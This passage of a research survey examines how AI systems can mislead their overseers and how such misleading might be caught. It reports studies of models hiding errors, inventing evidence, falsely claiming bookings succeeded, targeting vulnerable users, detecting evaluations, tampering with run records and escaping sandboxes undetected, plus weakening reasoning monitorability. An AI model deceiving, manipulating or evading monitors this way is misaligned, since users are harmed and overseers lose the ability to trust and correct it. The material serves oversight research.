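Minimal explanations make unravelling harder, because a system that gives a minimally complete explanation (MCE) leaves out almost everything, usually simply because it isn't needed. An overseer therefore can't treat every omission as bad news. An omission is informative only when the overseer has a right to expect an answer on that matter.

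An overseer who brings in a rival adviser still needs to be well informed. Milgrom and Roberts argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant issues and the parties' interests may not need competing advisers. For someone who lacks this knowledge, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information.

### Matching safeguards to the ways of misleading

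Four safeguards could make reconciliation harder to abuse. A program or person could check whether each update is true. The overseer could require a minimally monotonic explanation (MME), ask for every difference between the two models on named topics, or set the criterion that the explanation has to meet. The last three help only if the updates are true, so the table assumes that somebody is also checking this.

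| Way of misleading | Truth check | MME | Every difference on named topics | Overseer's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False update | stops it | no further help | no further help | no further help |
| Silence about a false belief | no | only if the truth would make another plan look better for the agent's goal | on those topics | if the truth would change the verdict |
| Choosing the most persuasive true facts | no | partly | on those topics | if other facts would change the verdict |
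| Steering what people do | false statements only | no | on those topics | if it covers the person's own choices |
| Choosing favourable tests | no | no | no | if it specifies the tests |
| A reason that played no part | no | no | no | no |

A truth check needs a source of information independent of the agent, which may be the overseer. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant for firefighting that lets its user reject individual updates. In their example, the system explains that the commander must alert the fire chief before deploying either rescuers or large engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines, and the system makes a new plan. Letting the overseer reject updates catches errors about things the overseer knows better than the system, but a more capable system would usually be explaining things the overseer doesn't know.

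Truth checks are also hard to extend to misleading statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), judges labelling persuasive conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

Requiring an MME would stop the delivery robot from falsely presenting the coast road as the best route, because the plan would stop looking optimal once the overseer learned the true cost of using the bridge. For the same reason, a plan that isn't optimal in the agent's model has no MME. But an MME can still leave out facts that count only against the overseer's goals, as with the deleted logs. When several MMEs exist, the agent can also choose between them.

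An overseer can take that choice away by asking for every difference on a named topic, such as what the plan deletes, spends or sends outside the organisation. The explanation would be longer than an MCE but much shorter than a full list of differences, and the agent couldn't use brevity to excuse an omission. The overseer still has to think of the right topics, but this is easier than thinking of the right facts, because the same list of topics can be used for many plans and other people can add to it after each failure.

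The overseer could use the test proposed earlier for plans that serve different goals: no remaining true fact should change the overseer's verdict. This covers dangers that nobody put on the list of topics. But the agent can cheat if it describes the overseer's goals or runs the test, so the overseer or an independent program has to do both.

None of the four safeguards shows whether the stated reason influenced the decision. For a language model, finding this out would still require evidence from its behaviour in other cases or from its internal activity.

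## Do language models mislead their overseers, and how can it be detected?

A language model can learn to mislead people through ordinary training, without anyone intending it, whereas a planner restricted to true facts gives a false explanation only if somebody removes that restriction. Training from human feedback makes approved outputs more likely, and evaluators base their approval on what they believe happened. Lang and Forré list cases in which this went wrong with simulated evaluators. In one, an agent succeeded by reaching a diamond and failed by reaching a ghost. The evaluator couldn't tell which it had reached, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model made a checklist look complete by editing a file without the evaluator's knowledge.

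Invented citations are a more familiar example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell them from real ones without checking. Checking takes a lot of work, so the people who rate answers tend to skip it.

### Hiding failures and overproving success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define two failures that can arise when the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log. Let J be the average true value of an agent's behaviour and J_obs the average value that evaluators think it has. E⁺ is the average amount by which they overestimate it, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, so

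J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Ordinary training from feedback maximises J_obs. Compared with the behaviour that is truly best, the result shows

- deceptive inflation if both E⁺ and J_obs are higher, so the agent looks better because evaluators overestimate it more
- overjustification if both E⁻ and J are lower, so evaluators underestimate the agent less, but it does less good.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work leaves the adviser better informed but wastes time they could have used to plan.

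Their main examples concern an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The values here are invented to show how each failure arises:

| Task | Choice | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky installation | Report errors | 2 | 2 |
| Risky installation | Hide errors | 1 | 2.8 |
| Safe installation | Short log | 5 | 2.5 |
| Safe installation | Long log | 3 | 3 |

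The risky installation works three times in four. Success is worth 4, a reported failure −4, and a hidden failure −8 because the user discovers it later. An evaluator who sees no message about the installation thinks the agent probably didn't try it, which is worth 0, and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%. The evaluator therefore scores a hidden failure at −0.8 instead of −8. This is better than the −4 for a reported failure, so training favours hiding errors. It would stop favouring this only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

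The safe installation always works and prints nothing. The evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent skipped it, and so values a success worth 5 at 2.5. A long log would prove that the installation worked, but it takes up time worth 2, which leaves a value of 3. Training therefore favours the long log, although printing nothing is better.

Making evaluators more suspicious is therefore only a partial solution. It can stop them from rewarding hidden failures, but evaluators who are too suspicious reward needless proof instead. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that agents switched between behaviours at almost exactly the levels of suspicion their theory predicted.

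They also prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that isn't truly best and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. In that case, the trained agent has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best agent, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

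Overjustification resembles explicable planning, in which a robot takes the longer corridor because the commander expects it to. In both cases, the system gives up some performance in return for a more favourable judgement from the overseer. But an explicable planner does this deliberately, and a planner that also considers the effort of explaining can keep the better plan and explain it when that is less of a burden than switching to a worse one. Training from feedback involves no such comparison, and the lost performance may go unnoticed.

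The agent could solve the problem of the long log with a single model update, by telling the evaluator that this installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The evaluator would then value the short log correctly. Telling the evaluator that the agent can hide errors, which is also true, would help with the risky installation. But training on approval rewards the agent for offering only the first fact, because the second would lower its ratings.

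### Human evaluators and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. For the stories, they used two kinds of reward, one based on general user preferences and the other designed for the task. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed their two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

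The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with 3 minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether the model produced an output before or after training.

| Training | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
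| Stories, task reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the stories, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

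These results now look less general than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the experiment had cut the stories short. In roughly 87% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

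Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer model, full stories and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' ratings. The 2024 experiment is better evidence about training in which rewards can't depend on the truth than about ordinary training. The same condition could arise in scalable oversight if a task is so hard that nobody assigning the rewards can tell right answers from wrong ones.

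### Singling out people who are easily swayed

A model trained on user feedback has information about the person who will rate it, which a model trained on feedback from paid raters usually lacks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users in four settings, including travel bookings and therapy-like conversations.

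In the booking task, the tool failed but users couldn't see the error, and they gave worse ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often engaged in deceptive inflation, either by saying that the booking had succeeded or by trying to talk the user out of the trip.

In the therapy setting, most simulated users disliked responses that encouraged harmful behaviour, but a vulnerable minority approved of them. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encourage their harmful behaviour, while responding appropriately to everyone else. This also happened when the background descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

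Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has only a 33% chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the behaviour at that percentage, with the trained model scoring no differently from the original.

Two countermeasures had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead.

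The researchers simulated the users and designed the settings to reward manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users, but not how often commercial chatbots do so. This is a warning for reconciliation, because a system that knows enough about its overseers to choose helpful facts could also use that knowledge to identify which of them it can mislead.

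### Deceptive explanations and knowledge of the listener

In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true, then received feedback from an accurate or a deceptive AI system. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more often than honest ones. According to MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), they also increased belief in false headlines more than deceptive verdicts alone did.

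The effect was weaker when an explanation was logically unrelated to the headline, so people were partly judging the reasoning. But people who thought they knew the subject were still misled, and some of them were misled more easily. Most participants were US citizens. The study tested how people respond to deception, not how often language models deceive.

It is less clear whether a model persuades better when it knows what someone believes. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, this information helped a model against a scripted opponent, but in the follow-up with real people, models out-persuaded humans with or without it. Hiding an overseer's beliefs from a model might prevent the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed, but it wouldn't stop the model from being persuasive. One-sided advice can also have a small effect, as it did on average for people judging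 COVID-19 claims.

### Evidence of scheming

Some researchers make the stronger claim that language models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare the evidence with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects relied on striking anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings and found that trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), make four criticisms:

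- Reliance on anecdotes: in a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired an online worker and pretended to be blind. The reports often left out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.
- Missing controls: a study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, although the model may simply have played badly.
- Unclear theory: researchers have told models to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut down, then treated wavering between the two as a sign of danger. Nobody would worry if a model wavered between two desserts after similar instructions.
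- Overstated language: one study concluded that models often recognise their own evaluations, because they could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use.

The paper does accept some results. In the chess study, for example, it agrees that OpenAI's o3 was cheating, because the model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

Later evidence answers part of the last criticism. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI in December, examines how well overseers can monitor AI systems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives its main figures. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. This concerned the model's own situation, not somebody else's transcript. It makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour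 elsewhere, though it isn't proof of scheming.

### Comparing an explanation with the records

The simplest way to check an explanation is to compare it with a record of what the system did. A tool log would have immediately exposed the false claims about bookings. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes another false claim that a log would expose, in which Qwen3.6-27B said it had run some code when it hadn't, and repeated this when the user asked about it.

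Records are less useful against misleading statements that don't contradict them. If a chatbot fails to book a trip and then discourages the trip by mentioning bad weather, the log shows the failed booking but not that it was why the chatbot brought up the weather. Logs also come too late for an overseer who must approve a plan in advance. The overseer could ask for a trial run on a copy of the system, which in the deleted-logs example would reveal the deletion before any harm was done.

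The agent must not be able to alter the records of its own run. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with such records, according to 凤凰网科技. The agents' written reasoning still showed what they were doing, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

Somebody also has to notice the important entries. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so about 16% of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all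 the escapes that required the most complex actions.

### Training an observer to predict behaviour

Testing whether an explanation predicts a model's answers in new cases can expose a false account of the model's reasons. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses such tests for training. It adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant that talks to users, but it answers questions about the assistant, and training rewards it only for accuracy.

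The training has two stages:

1. The observer learns from examples. It predicts how the assistant will respond to a request, or works out a hidden instruction from the response, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate.
2. It practises harder predictions, including how likely a behaviour would be if the request were different. The researchers run the assistant on the changed request and penalise the squared error. If the observer says 80% and the true figure is 30%, for example, the penalty is 0.5², or 0.25.

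The researchers then tested several methods on five kinds of misconduct not included in the training, such as flattery, false answers and cheating on coding tasks. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random example of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same training for the assistant, which reports on itself | 0.877 |
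| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Tool that translates internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

On average, the observer training also made the assistant easier to monitor with every other method. But the observer scored best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, the second stage of training raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the score of another model that read the transcript and reasoned about it.

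A detector with a high score can still raise many false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of misconduct and wrongly flags 10% of innocent cases. If 1 case in 100 involves misconduct, only about 8% of its warnings will be correct. The study also covers only one fairly small model, and its coding test had only 40 examples. Because the observer and the assistant share a network, they could also share blind spots.

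### Having a separate system choose the facts

An independent system, instead of the agent, could choose what to tell the overseer. It would compare the overseer's beliefs with the files, tests and tool records, then report the differences that matter to the decision. The agent could then no longer choose the most persuasive facts or leave out awkward ones. In the deleted-logs example, a system that examined the quick action could report the deletion even if the agent didn't mention it.

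Planning programs already compute such differences from explicit models, but a language-model agent has no explicit model of its goals and costs. An independent system can therefore check facts about the task much more easily than it can check the agent's reasons.

A different model may also learn less about an agent than can be learned from the agent's own network. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen3.6-27B as the observer, and they scored only 0.684 and 0.647. An overseer may have to choose between a system with better access to the agent and one that is more independent of it, or use both and investigate when they disagree.

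### Reading how a model represents its user

If a chatbot treats gullible users differently, its internal activity must distinguish them from other users. Researchers could train a probe on this activity to detect whether the model treats its overseer as an expert, a beginner or someone easily swayed. The probe might work even when the model writes nothing about the user.

But finding such a representation would not show that the model misuses it, because a good teacher also needs to know what a student understands. To show misuse, researchers would have to change the user's description while keeping the request the same, then check whether the model leaves out a warning for one person that it gives to another. Williams and colleagues similarly compared vulnerable and other versions of the same simulated user. In the comparisons they describe, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour only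 with the vulnerable version, and in its written reasoning it usually justified this as being for the user's own good.

Probes can also fail outside the cases used to train them. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance at detecting wrong programs from the model they had trained themselves. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cautions that such a result shows only that the probe didn't transfer to the new task. The network may still contain a signal that another probe could find.

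Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words don't need a separate probe for every question. But they can recover only what is decodable from that activity, and they sometimes invent details. An overseer would still need to test a tool's description of what the model "thinks" of them against the model's behaviour.

### Monitoring at the end of 2026

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

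Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't measure how often they leave content out without being told to.

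Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic language modelling and some changes in network design make models better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control its written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

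AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, an overseer who wants a reconciling explanation may not find the fact that decided a plan anywhere in the text.
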